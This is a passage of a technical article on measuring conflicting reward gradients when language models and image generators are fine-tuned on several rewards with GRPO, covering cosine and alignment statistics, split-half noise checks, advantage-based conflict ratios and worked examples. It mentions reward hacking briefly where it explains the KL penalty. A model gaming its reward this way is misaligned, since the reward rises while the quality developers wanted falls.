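# Conflicting reward gradients in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning: how to measure them and combine them into one update

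## How one model is trained on several rewards

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of language models and image generators. The model produces outputs, and a program or a second model gives each one a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers usually care about more than one quality. An answer to a mathematics problem, for example, should be correct, short and easy to follow. They therefore often train one model on several rewards at once, usually adding them together with fixed weights.

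Training on each reward alone would change the model's parameters in a different way. These changes can point in opposing directions, so a step that raises the weighted total of the rewards may lower one of them. We need only a few definitions from reinforcement learning and calculus to state exactly when this happens.

### Two examples: a mathematics answer and an image

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, train language models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The prompt is one problem, and a rollout is one answer that the model samples for it during training. Three rules, taken over from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, give each rollout a 0 or a 1:

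- Accuracy is 1 if the last boxed answer in the rollout matches the reference answer.
- Conciseness is 1 if the rollout has fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than the running average over all training rollouts so far.
- Clarity is 1 if the rollout contains a boxed answer and visible steps, meaning at least two numbered items or bullets, or at least two words such as "first" and "then".

The rules are crude. A wrong answer laid out in steps earns full marks for clarity, for instance.

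*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives reward formulas for images that can be applied to a prompt such as "three apples under a sign that says OPEN". The reward for legible text is max(1 − N_e/N_ref, 0), where N_e is the smallest number of character edits that turns the text in the image into the requested text, and N_ref is the length of the requested text. A sign that reads OPFN needs one edit to match the four-letter word, so it scores 0.75. For correct objects, a detector counts the apples, and the reward is 1 − |N_gen − N_ref|/N_ref, where N_gen is the number found and N_ref is now the number requested. Two apples instead of three score 0.67. No such formula exists for how good a picture looks, so *Flow-GRPO* uses PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of images for the same prompt.

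Liu and colleagues train for these goals separately. *MARBLE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a single image generator on five rewards at once: text legibility, object correctness, and three learned scores for general quality and fit to the prompt.

### From rewards to advantages

A raw reward carries little information without a comparison. A model learns nothing from a correct answer to a problem it always solves, but if the problem is hard, the answer is worth reinforcing. The advantage of a rollout is how much better it scored on a reward than comparable rollouts for the same prompt.

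GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and compares each one with the rest of its group. The advantage of rollout i on reward k is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_k,i = (r_k,i − mean_k) / std_k

GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average for a group of rollouts from the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. Rollouts above the average get a positive advantage and those below it a negative one. An older method, PPO, gets its comparison from a second trained network, often about as large as the model itself, which GRPO doesn't need. If all the rewards in a group are identical, every rollout gets an advantage of zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning on that reward, as *NGRPO* (2025) points out.

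Suppose the model writes four answers to one problem. The table gives the reward for each and, in brackets, the advantage.

| Rollout | Accuracy | Conciseness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, in steps, correct | 1 (+0.87) | 0 (−0.87) | 1 (+0.87) |
| Bare answer, correct | 1 (+0.87) | 1 (+0.87) | 0 (−0.87) |
| Bare answer, wrong | 0 (−0.87) | 1 (+0.87) | 0 (−0.87) |
| Long, in steps, wrong | 0 (−0.87) | 0 (−0.87) | 1 (+0.87) |

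In this invented group, conciseness and clarity have opposite advantages on every rollout. Writing out the steps raises the clarity reward but uses more tokens, which lowers the conciseness reward.

### From advantages to a direction in parameter space

A model's parameters θ are a list of numbers, often billions of them. The list defines a point in a space with one axis per parameter. A change to the model is then a vector in that space, with a direction and a length. Training makes many small changes of this kind, one after another.

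Let J_k(θ) be the average reward k that the model earns with parameters θ. The gradient of J_k is the direction in which J_k rises fastest. Computing it looks difficult, because the reward rules are not smooth functions of the parameters: a boxed answer is right or wrong. The policy gradient avoids the problem by differentiating the probability of each rollout and leaving the reward as a fixed number. Write π_θ(x) for the probability that the model produces rollout x. The average reward is the sum over all x of π_θ(x) r_k(x), and the gradient of π_θ(x) equals π_θ(x) times the gradient of log π_θ(x), so

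∇J_k(θ) = E[ r_k(x) ∇log π_θ(x) ]

The expectation runs over rollouts that the model itself samples. A baseline that does not depend on x can be subtracted from r_k without changing the result, since the probabilities always sum to 1 and the extra term averages to zero. With advantages in place of raw rewards, the estimate from N rollouts is

g_k = (1/N) Σ_i A_k,i ∇log π_θ(x_i)

This is the per-reward gradient, g_k. Each rollout contributes the direction that would make it more likely, multiplied by its advantage, so a negative advantage makes the rollout less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts, so under GRPO g_k is the direction that most steeply increases a reweighted average of reward k.

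Policy-gradient training has to be adapted for many image generators, because they turn random noise into a picture by a fixed calculation, which leaves no probabilities to differentiate after the initial noise. Liu and colleagues, in *Flow-GRPO*, restore these probabilities by adding fresh noise at each step. Zhao and colleagues instead replace the policy gradient with the gradient of a different loss. This loss has one term that moves the model towards a rollout and another that moves it away, and the advantage sets the balance between them.

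The algorithm computes g_k on a mini-batch, the small set of prompts and rollouts used in one training step. All the per-reward gradients come from the same rollouts, and only the advantages differ. For the four answers in the table, the gradients for conciseness and clarity are therefore exact opposites. A real mini-batch holds many prompts, and the other prompts may make the two gradients less opposed. Each g_k is an estimate that varies somewhat from one mini-batch to the next.

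Most methods also subtract a KL penalty, a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model. The penalty guards against reward hacking, where the reward rises while quality or variety falls. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without it, image quality held up but the variety of the images collapsed. *DeepSeekMath* adds the penalty to the loss rather than to the reward, with β = 0.04, which keeps the advantages simple. Zhao and colleagues also keep the penalty separate from the rewards to be balanced, using the reward gradients to determine which qualities to improve and the penalty to limit how far the model drifts.

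### Three places to combine the rewards

A training step needs one update direction d, however many rewards there are, so the reward signals must be combined at some point between scoring the outputs and updating the parameters.

The usual method is to combine the rewards into a weighted sum, r = Σ w_k r_k, compute one advantage from that total, and then compute one gradient from the advantage. These later steps use only the total, so they don't depend on how much each reward contributed to it.

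To combine rewards at the advantage, the algorithm normalizes each reward within its group and then takes a weighted sum of the advantages, Σ w_k A_k. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this differs from summing the rewards first, using two rollouts and two 0-or-1 rewards of equal weight. One rollout fails on both rewards. If the other satisfies one reward, the totals are 0 and 1; if it satisfies both, the totals are 0 and 2. Normalizing the totals gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, so satisfying the second reward adds nothing to the signal. Normalizing each reward before adding gives −0.71 and +0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and +1.41 in the second.

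The advantage computed from a weighted sum of rewards equals Σ w_k (std_k/std) A_k, where w_k is the weight on reward k, A_k is the advantage computed from that reward alone, and std_k and std are the standard deviations of that reward and of the total within the group. The effective weight on each reward therefore changes from prompt to prompt with the spread of the scores, whatever weights the developer chose. Equal weights on the raw rewards may also not give them equal influence when their units differ. In Zhao and colleagues' results, for example, PickScore is near 22, while CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its text, is below 0.3.

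An algorithm that combines rewards at the gradient stage first computes a separate gradient for each reward, g_1 to g_K, and then combines these into one update direction, d. The simplest choice is a weighted sum, d = Σ w_k g_k, but it often has no advantage over a weighted sum of the rewards. Lu and colleagues prove that under REINFORCE, the plain form of the policy gradient, the gradient of a weighted sum of rewards equals the same weighted sum of the per-reward gradients. Group normalization breaks this equality, as the algebra above shows, and so does clipping, which GRPO and PPO use to limit how much one update can change the probability of an output. To keep the equality, Lu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the rewards and raised the clipping threshold from the usual 0.2 to 100, which in practice switches clipping off.

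Computing a separate gradient g_k for each reward lets an algorithm use the angles between the gradients to choose new weights on every mini-batch. The direct implementation requires one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) per reward.

### What a small step does to each reward

Regardless of how the algorithm builds d, the reward part of the update moves the parameters from θ to θ + ηd, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Zhao and colleagues minimise a loss, so they write θ − ηd. This changes the sign of both d and the gradients, so the inner products between them stay the same.

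The effect on reward k follows from the first terms of a Taylor expansion:

J_k(θ + ηd) = J_k(θ) + η⟨g_k, d⟩ + terms of order η²

Here g_k is the exact gradient, and the inner product ⟨g_k, d⟩ is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. For small η the last terms are negligible, so the step changes reward k by about η⟨g_k, d⟩. The reward rises if the inner product is positive and falls if it is negative, even if every other reward goes up.

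The rule holds only for small steps, and its predictions are only as accurate as the mini-batch's estimate of the true gradient. Optimizers such as AdamW, which Zhao and colleagues use, also rescale each parameter's share of the step, so the direction actually taken differs somewhat from d.

The sign of the inner product depends only on the angle between the two arrows, which the cosine expresses on a scale from −1 to 1:

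cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. Two rewards conflict on a mini-batch if the cosine between their gradients is negative. A small step along either gradient then lowers the other reward. Likewise, an update direction opposes reward k if cos(d, g_k) is negative.

A small step can improve two conflicting rewards at once unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because otherwise some direction between them has a positive inner product with each. Parameters are Pareto-stationary if no small step improves every reward to first order, that is, if no direction d makes all the ⟨g_k, d⟩ positive. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights α_k that sum to 1, equals zero. The second condition implies the first because if Σ α_k g_k = 0, then Σ α_k ⟨g_k, d⟩ = 0 for every d, so the inner products cannot all be positive.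 The four answers in the table, taken alone, meet the condition because the gradients for conciseness and clarity cancel at equal weights.

Pareto stationarity is a local property and is weaker than Pareto optimality. Lu and colleagues define a solution as Pareto-optimal if no other available solution improves one objective without worsening at least one other. When the objectives are smooth and the parameters are unconstrained, a Pareto-optimal model is also Pareto-stationary, but training can reach a Pareto-stationary point even when better models exist elsewhere.

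### A running example

Three gradients in a space of only two parameters are enough to show the problem:

g1 = (4, 0), g2 = (0, 1), g3 = (−0.6, 0.8)

The first gradient has length 4 and the other two have length 1. Gradients 1 and 2 are at right angles. Gradients 2 and 3 largely agree, with a cosine of 0.8, while gradients 1 and 3 conflict, with a cosine of −0.6.

Adding the gradients with equal weights gives d = (3.4, 1.8). Its inner products with g1, g2 and g3 are 13.6, 1.8 and −0.6. With η = 0.01, the step raises reward 1 by about 0.136 and reward 2 by about 0.018, and lowers reward 3 by about 0.006. The total still rises by about 0.148, so a developer who watched only the total would see progress.

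The −0.6 is the sum of g3's inner products with the three gradients. Its inner product with itself is 1 and with g2 is 0.8, but its inner product with the long gradient g1 is −2.4, which outweighs both. The three rewards are still not at a Pareto-stationary point, because the direction (1, 1) has inner products of 4, 1 and 0.2 with g1, g2 and g3, so a small step along it would raise all three rewards.

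## Measuring the conflict on a mini-batch

A developer can check for conflict at any training step by computing each reward's gradient on the same mini-batch and comparing the gradients' directions. This takes one backward pass per reward, so it is better suited to occasional use than to logging at every step.

### Computing one gradient per reward

Zhao and colleagues give the procedure for a training run on several GPUs. The model samples one batch of rollouts, and the program scores every rollout with all K rewards. For each reward, the program computes the advantages, builds a loss from them and runs a backward pass. It then copies the gradient into one long vector and clears the stored gradient. All K backward passes reuse the same forward pass.

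Each GPU processes only part of the batch, so the program must average each g_k across the GPUs before it computes any cosines. A single GPU's gradient is noisier than the average, and averaging the per-GPU cosines doesn't give the cosine of the averaged gradients. Standard multi-GPU training software averages gradients automatically during every backward pass. Zhao and colleagues turn this off and average the K vectors after extracting all of them.

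All the statistics for a weighted sum of gradients follow from a K × K table of inner products, ⟨g_j, g_k⟩. For the running example, with g1 = (4, 0), g2 = (0, 1) and g3 = (−0.6, 0.8), the table is:

| | g1 | g2 | g3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 16 | 0 | −2.4 |
| g2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| g3 | −2.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

The columns add up to 13.6, 1.8 and −0.6, the inner products already found for the equal-weight sum d. Their total, 14.8, is the squared length of d, so d has length 3.85.

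The result also depends on how d is defined. Zhao and colleagues take d before the optimizer rescales it and leave out the KL penalty. A developer who wants to measure the actual step can instead set d to the new parameters minus the old ones, so that it includes the optimizer's rescaling, any momentum from earlier batches and the penalty.

### Five statistics

The pairwise cosine, cos(g_j, g_k), compares the gradients of two rewards and does not depend on how they are combined into an update. Cosines ignore length, so the three values in the running example (0, −0.6 and 0.8) do not show that g1 is long enough to dominate the sum.

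The other four statistics start from the alignments cos(d, g_k), one for each reward. For the equal-weight sum they are 0.884, 0.468 and −0.156.

| Statistic | Definition | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-reward alignment | smallest alignment, min_k cos(d, g_k) | −0.156 |
| Mean alignment | average of the K alignments | 0.399 |
| Variance across rewards | average squared distance of the alignments from their mean | 0.18 |
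| Conflict rate | share of mini-batches whose worst-reward alignment is negative | needs several batches |

A negative worst-reward alignment doesn't show how many rewards a small step along d would lower, or by how much. The change in reward k is about η‖d‖‖g_k‖cos(d, g_k), so a reward with a cosine of −0.156 and a small gradient can fall less than one with a cosine of −0.05 and a large gradient. The worst-reward alignment also tends to fall as the number of rewards grows, so it is risky to compare its value between a run on two rewards and a run on five.

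Mean alignment can be positive even when the update works against one reward, as in the example, where the mean is 0.399. The mean alignment of any direction is the inner product of its unit vector with the average of the K unit gradients, so it can't exceed the length of that average. In the running example this maximum is 0.615, and only the direction of the summed unit gradients reaches it. A direction chosen to protect the worst-aligned reward will therefore usually have a lower mean.

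Variance measures how evenly d aligns with the reward gradients, so it can be low even when d opposes all of them. A direction with a cosine of −0.1 to every gradient has a variance of zero. With few rewards, the choice of divisor also matters. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K would raise the variance in the example from 0.18 to 0.27.

The conflict rate counts a worst-reward alignment of −0.001 the same as one of −0.9. It is also a proportion, so an estimate from a few mini-batches is very uncertain.

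### Why pairwise cosines and alignments can disagree

Two rewards can conflict with each other even though the update opposes neither. For an equal-weight sum of gradients, the inner product with g_k is

⟨g_k, d⟩ = ‖g_k‖² + Σ_{j≠k} ‖g_j‖ ‖g_k‖ cos(g_j, g_k)

Dividing by ‖g_k‖ shows that the sum opposes reward k exactly when

Σ_{j≠k} ‖g_j‖ cos(g_j, g_k) < −‖g_k‖

If no pairwise cosine is negative, the left side can't be negative, so the sum opposes no reward. But a negative cosine doesn't guarantee a conflict with the update. The sum of two gradients of equal length never opposes either of them, however wide the angle between them. With five gradients of equal length, the sum opposes a given gradient only if that gradient's average cosine with the other four is below −0.25.

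Gradients of unequal length conflict much more easily. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, their sum opposes the shorter one whenever the cosine between them is below −0.1.

For reward 3 in the running example, the left side is 4 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = −1.6, which is below −1. Shrinking g1 to length 1 leaves the pairwise cosines unchanged but raises the left side to −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2. The alignments of the new sum are 0.217, 0.976 and 0.651, so it no longer opposes any reward.

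### Measurements on an image generator and on language models

Zhao and colleagues measured alignments on an image generator with five rewards. They compared their harmonized direction with a weighted sum, here the plain average of the five per-reward gradients. The first three rows below are averages over the mini-batches.

| Statistic | Weighted sum of gradients | Harmonized direction |
|---|---|---|
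| Worst-reward alignment | −0.135 | +0.372 |
| Mean alignment | 0.456 | 0.401 |
| Variance across rewards | 0.161 | 0.006 |
| Conflict rate | 80% | 0% |

The measurement covers only five mini-batches, so 80% means four out of five. The exact 95% binomial interval for that result runs from about 28% to 99%. This interval assumes that the mini-batches are independent draws, and batches from neighbouring steps of a single run would carry less information. The result is good evidence that the averaged gradient sometimes opposes a reward in this setting, but the problem could affect anywhere from about a third of the batches to nearly all of them.

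The 0% for the harmonized direction is not really an empirical finding, because Zhao and colleagues compute the direction so that it opposes none of the input gradients and then measure it against those same gradients. The sizes of the changes in alignment are more informative. The worst-reward alignment rose by 0.507, while the mean alignment fell by only 0.055.

The weighted sum in this measurement also differs from the one in the baseline that Zhao and colleagues trained for comparison, because the baseline adds rewards rather than gradients. The 80% figure therefore applies to an update that is similar but not identical to the baseline's.

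Lu and Jiang tracked pairwise cosines through training on three language models and found much less conflict, with cosines that stayed mostly non-negative and drifted towards zero. They conclude that their objectives are only weakly coupled, with neither strong cooperation nor lasting opposition between them. Yet in 19 of their 30 training runs on MATH-500 with the unclipped policy gradient, accuracy fell from its peak while another objective improved. A reward can therefore decline during a run even when the pairwise cosines show little conflict.

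Lu and Jiang measured pairwise cosines, while Zhao and colleagues measured alignments with an update, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. The image generator's figures also imply a lower bound on its average pairwise cosine, c. The squared length of the average of five unit gradients is 1/5 + (4/5)c. Mean alignment can't exceed the length of that average, so a mean of 0.456 requires c to be at least (0.456² − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.01.

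The ten pairwise cosines on the image generator must therefore have averaged at least slightly above zero, even though the averaged gradient opposed at least one reward in four of the five mini-batches. Some pairs must have had negative cosines, and long gradients may have magnified their effect. Zhao and colleagues write that different reward models can produce gradients of drastically different scales. A developer who looked only at the average pairwise cosine would have seen little sign of this conflict.

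### Separating conflict from noise

Negative cosines also appear when there is only one reward. *GUPO* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate gradient for each prompt in a mini-batch under ordinary GRPO and compared the gradients in pairs. Of 563 pairs, 262 (46.5%) had a negative cosine. This is close to the 50% expected if positive and negative cosines were equally likely, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the pairs were independent.

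Some of this disagreement may be real, since different problems may need different changes to the model. Guo and colleagues tested whether it matters by updating the same checkpoint once with each of several mini-batches and measuring the improvement in negative log-likelihood on a fixed validation set. Mini-batches with a high share of negative pairs had a lower median improvement, and some made the validation score worse. Their "conflict rate" is the share of negative pairs within one mini-batch, so it can't be compared with the 80% for the image generator.

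A cosine between two rewards means little, then, without knowing how much one reward's gradient disagrees with itself. A developer can measure this noise floor by splitting the batch:

1. Split the prompts at random into halves A and B, keeping all rollouts for a prompt together because GRPO computes their advantages as a group.
2. Compute every per-reward gradient on each half.
3. For each reward k, compute h_k, the cosine between its gradient on A and its gradient on B.
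4. For each pair of rewards, compute the cosine between g_j on A and g_k on B.
5. Repeat with several random splits and average.

Suppose that each half-batch gradient is the true gradient s_k plus independent noise with average squared length σ_k². The inner product of the two halves is then about ‖s_k‖², because the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other. Each half has a squared length of about ‖s_k‖² + σ_k², so

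h_k ≈ ‖s_k‖² / (‖s_k‖² + σ_k²)

h_k is about 0.5 if the noise in each half's gradient is as long as the true gradient, and about 0.1 if it is three times as long. The full-batch gradient is more reliable because it averages the two halves. Its cosine with the true gradient is about √(2h_k/(1 + h_k)), which is only 0.43 for h_k = 0.1, so a direction that agrees with the measured gradient may still oppose the true one.

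Noise also pulls the cosine between different rewards towards zero. The cosine measured across the two halves is about the true cosine multiplied by √(h_j h_k). If h is 0.1 for both rewards, a strong conflict with a true cosine of −0.6 is measured as about −0.06. Dividing the measured cosine by √(h_j h_k) corrects for this on average, but the result is unstable when either h is close to zero.

The gradients being compared have to come from different halves because gradients from the same rollouts share sampling noise. In the four mathematics answers discussed earlier, the gradients for conciseness and clarity were exactly opposite, but another sample of answers to the same problem might have included a short, step-by-step answer that scored well on both.

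Lu and Jiang's cosines may approach zero because the objectives are weakly coupled, as they suggest, but noise could have a similar effect. In their equal-weight runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, clarity ended at 0.99. At that point, almost every group of rollouts has identical clarity scores and therefore zero advantage, so the clarity gradient is estimated from very few prompts. A split-half check would show how much of the drift toward zero comes from noise.

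The same split gives a fairer test of a harmonized direction d. The developer computes d on half A and measures its alignment with the gradients on half B. The construction of d guarantees a conflict rate of zero only on half A, so a low rate on half B would be evidence that d works beyond the rollouts used to compute it.

### Estimating conflict from the advantages

Developers can get a cheaper signal from the advantages, which training computes anyway. Writing out the inner product of two per-reward gradients shows how the two are related:

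⟨g_j, g_k⟩ = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_l A_j,i A_k,l ⟨∇log π_θ(x_i), ∇log π_θ(x_l)⟩

When i = l, the term is A_j,i A_k,i times a squared length. It is negative when the advantages of rollout i under rewards j and k have opposite signs. A conflict rate based on advantages counts these rollouts and ignores the terms that link different rollouts, so it needs no extra backward passes.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, define the conflict ratio as the share of rollouts whose advantages disagree in sign, with zeros treated as neutral. They also give a softer score for each rollout:

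SNR_i = |Σ_k w_k A_k,i| / Σ_k |w_k A_k,i|

A small constant in the score's denominator prevents division by zero. The score is 1 if all the advantages have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. A rollout counts as conflicting when its score is at or below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.8.

Liu and colleagues tracked the conflict ratio while training models to call software tools. On some models the conflicts came early and soon declined, while on others they lasted longer or peaked later. Three rewards (correctness, format and length) produced more early conflict than correctness and length alone. With rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, the conflict persisted throughout training.

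The difference in the ratio between two and three rewards partly follows from the definition. If the signs were independent coin tosses, they would differ on 50% of rollouts with two rewards. At least one sign would differ from the others on 75% of rollouts with three rewards and about 94% with five. Ratios are therefore comparable between runs only when the number of rewards is the same.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the softer score identifies useful rollouts. For each prompt, they ranked the rollouts by score and trained on either the better or the worse half. The model trained on the better half made 61.8% of its tool calls correctly, compared with 60.7% for the worse half and 61.6% for all the rollouts. They expected this order, but the differences are too small to show whether the score identifies useful rollouts, because the standard deviation between evaluation runs was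 about 2 percentage points for the model trained on all the rollouts.

The four mathematics answers show how far an advantage-based conflict rate can depart from the conflict between the gradients. Every answer has at least one positive and one negative advantage, so the conflict ratio is 100%, and every answer has a score of 1/3. When we add the three advantages with equal weights, conciseness and clarity cancel, so the update is the accuracy gradient. If the four rollouts' gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, the accuracy gradient is at right angles to the conciseness and clarity gradients. To first order, the update then neither improves nor worsens those two rewards.

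The sign of an advantage also depends on the other rollouts in the group. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, measured how much this matters on a tool-calling task. They kept a set of responses fixed and changed the responses used for comparison:

| Change to the comparison group | Labels that changed, two rewards | Labels that changed, three rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Group grows from 4 to 64 | 16.2% | 27.1% |
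| Different peers, group of 4 | 9.2% | 15.9% |
| Different peers, group of 64 | 5.4% | 6.1% |

With small groups, part of the measured conflict therefore depends on which other rollouts the model happened to sample. Larger groups make the labels more stable but require more sampling.

Xu and colleagues compare rollouts in pairs, using only the two rollouts' scores instead of the group average. One rollout Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. If each rollout is better on a different reward, neither dominates and the pair is in conflict. They found that 88.4% of the rollouts that the sign rule marks as conflicting dominated or were dominated by at least one other rollout in their group with two rewards, and 86.7% with three.

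The same thing happens with the four mathematics answers. The correct answer in steps dominates the wrong answer in steps, and the correct bare answer dominates the wrong bare one. The other four of the six pairs conflict, so counting pairs gives a conflict rate of 67%, whereas the sign rule marks every rollout in the group. Neither figure accounts for the lengths of the gradients or the angles between them, so a developer still needs the K backward passes to find out whether a particular update would lower a reward.

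## Finding out why the rewards pull apart

An update can oppose a reward for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. Rescaling the gradients won't help if the model can't write an answer that is both brief and complete, and changing the rewards is wasted effort if the conflict is only sampling noise. The cause is easier to find because all the per-reward gradients come from the same rollouts.

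### What a shared batch implies

Write s_i for ∇log π_θ(x_i), the direction that makes rollout i more likely. In this notation, the per-reward gradient is

g_k = (1/N) Σ_i A_k(x_i) s_i

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the same form for a single reward. The s_i are the same for every reward, so the inner product ⟨g_j, g_k⟩ depends only on the two rewards' advantages and the inner products ⟨s_i, s_l⟩ between rollouts.

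In the simplest case, the s_i are all equally long and at right angles to each other. Only the terms with i = l remain, so

cos(g_j, g_k) = Σ_i A_j,i A_k,i / √(Σ_i A_j,i² · Σ_i A_k,i²)

GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so this is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Take four answers to one problem, with a brevity reward that depends on length:

| Rollout | Accuracy advantage | Brevity advantage |
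|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1 | −1 |
| Medium, correct | 1 | 0 |
| Medium, wrong | −1 | 0 |
| Short, wrong | −1 | 1 |

The products in each row add up to −2. The two lists have lengths 2 and √2, so the cosine is −2/(2√2) = −0.71.

*CorrGRPO* (2026), a variant of GRPO, uses the correlations between rewards within each group to set the size of the group's update. It doesn't change the direction of the group's gradient, so it can't resolve a conflict within a single prompt.

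Real rollouts for one prompt overlap because they often share phrases and reasoning steps. The approximation still holds if the overlap is uniform. When every pair of s_i has the same cosine c, the shared part cancels because the advantages sum to zero. Every inner product of the gradients, including each gradient's with itself, is then multiplied by 1 − c, so the cosine between the gradients is still −0.71.

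Uneven overlap can reverse the result. Suppose the long correct answer has a cosine of 0.6 with both wrong answers, the medium correct answer has a cosine of 0.6 with the short wrong one, and all other pairs are at right angles. With the same advantages, the cosine between the accuracy and brevity gradients is now +0.71. A small step along the accuracy gradient makes the long correct answer less likely, because lowering the probability of the two wrong answers also lowers the probability of the long correct one.

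*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect in practice, where penalizing wrong answers can leave correct ones barely more likely, or less likely than before. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links this effect to wrong answers whose internal representations resemble those of correct ones. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DaGRPO*, trace it to shared tokens. When a correct and a wrong answer contain the same token after the same text, the correct answer's advantage raises the token's probability and the wrong answer's advantage lowers it. This can all happen with a single reward, so opposing rollouts do not by themselves show that rewards conflict.

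Mishra and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the rollouts' contributions to the gradient, which is roughly the number of directions they span. On grade-school mathematics it stayed near 2, even with eight rollouts per prompt. If the s_i were equally long and at right angles, eight rollouts with 0-or-1 rewards would have an effective rank of at least 3.5 whenever their rewards differed. The s_i must therefore have overlapped or differed in length there, so the correlation of the advantages is only a first guess at the cosine.

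The loss that Zhao and colleagues use for image generators adds a term to each rollout's gradient. The usual part is proportional to the rollout's advantage and plays the role of A_k(x_i)s_i. The added term doesn't depend on the advantage. It pulls the model back towards the older copy that the loss uses for comparison, and it vanishes when the two models are equal. Every g_k contains this same pull, which tends to raise the pairwise cosines.

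### Four causes and how to recognize them

Unequal gradient size is the easiest cause to identify. The developer rescales every gradient to length 1 and adds them again. If the sum no longer opposes any reward, as in the running example, unequal size was the cause.

Normalizing the advantages removes differences in the rewards' units, but the gradients can still differ in length, because prompts on which all rollouts score the same add nothing to the gradient. If the s_i are equally long and at right angles to each other, a reward whose scores vary on only 4% of prompts has a gradient one-fifth as long as a reward whose scores vary on all of them.

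Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the conflict on their image generator to what they call specialist samples, which are rollouts that are informative for some rewards and not for others. For example, a picture of a cat gives no information about the model's ability to draw legible text, and a picture with perfect lettering may look only average. When the algorithm adds the rewards before computing advantages, the other scores dilute the useful signal. Suppose five rewards vary equally and independently within a group. A rollout with an advantage of 2 on text and average scores on everything else then gets a combined advantage of only 2/√5, or 0.89.

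A developer can find specialist samples by counting the prompts on which each reward's scores vary. If two rewards mostly vary on different prompts and the cosine between their gradients is near zero, specialist samples are a likely cause of slow progress. Zhao and colleagues plot the advantages of individual rollouts and note that few are positive on all five rewards. That alone is weak evidence of specialist samples, because five independent advantages, each with an even chance of being positive, would all be positive only 3% of the time.

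Specialist samples also don't fully explain why an update would oppose a reward. If two rewards vary on entirely different prompts, one of the advantages is zero for every rollout. The correlation is then zero, and a sum of orthogonal gradients doesn't oppose any of them. Dilution weakens the update for a reward, but an update that opposes the reward must have another cause, such as overlap between the s_i of different prompts.

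Sampling noise produces cosines that change sign from one random half of the batch to the other and shrink towards zero as the number of rollouts grows. Correlations within small groups are very noisy. If the lengths in the table above had nothing to do with correctness, a third of the possible arrangements would still give a correlation of −0.71. For two unrelated rewards, the correlation within a group of n rollouts has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.58 for four rollouts and 0.13 for 64.

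In a real trade-off, outputs that score well on one reward tend to score badly on another. The negative correlation persists across batches and larger samples, including on prompts where both rewards vary. Lu and Jiang built such a trade-off into their training on IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check. Their helpfulness reward is min(words/150, 1), which rises with length up to 150 words, while their conciseness reward favours answers shorter than the running average. If that average is 100 words, a 60-word answer scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for conciseness, while a 150-word answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for conciseness.

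Even this trade-off depends on what the model currently writes. If its answers average 200 words, a 150-word answer earns full marks on both rewards. When Lu and Jiang put 55% of the weight on helpfulness, the model ended at 0.99 for helpfulness and 0.96 for conciseness. But the third reward, the share of instructions followed, ended at 0.61, compared with 0.69 under equal weights.

Training on each reward alone is an expensive but informative test. Lu and Jiang did this on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small language model:

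| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Training on accuracy also improves clarity, but training on conciseness severely reduces both accuracy and clarity. Accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak when the model trained on accuracy alone, compared with 0.141 when it trained on other rewards too, so general instability explains only part of the larger drop. The pressure to write short answers is the most likely cause of the rest.

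The same three rewards caused no such decline on Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger and newer model. Its accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while its answers shrank from about 1,900 tokens to about 650. A model that starts with very long answers can shorten them a lot before it loses any necessary steps, so whether the rewards conflict depends on the model as well as on how the rewards are defined.

### The local covariance law

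To predict whether an update will lower a reward, Lu and Jiang compare that reward with s, the combined score that the model is trained to increase. Under their local covariance law, a small step to increase s raises a reward r_m if r_m and s have a positive covariance over the model's own outputs, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. The correlation between two rewards doesn't show whether an update will lower either of them.

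The proof starts with a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability of output y. The training step chooses the new distribution q that maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from p:

E_q[s] − (1/η) KL(q ‖ p)

The solution multiplies each probability by exp(ηs(y)) and rescales so that they sum to 1. For small η, this gives

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)]

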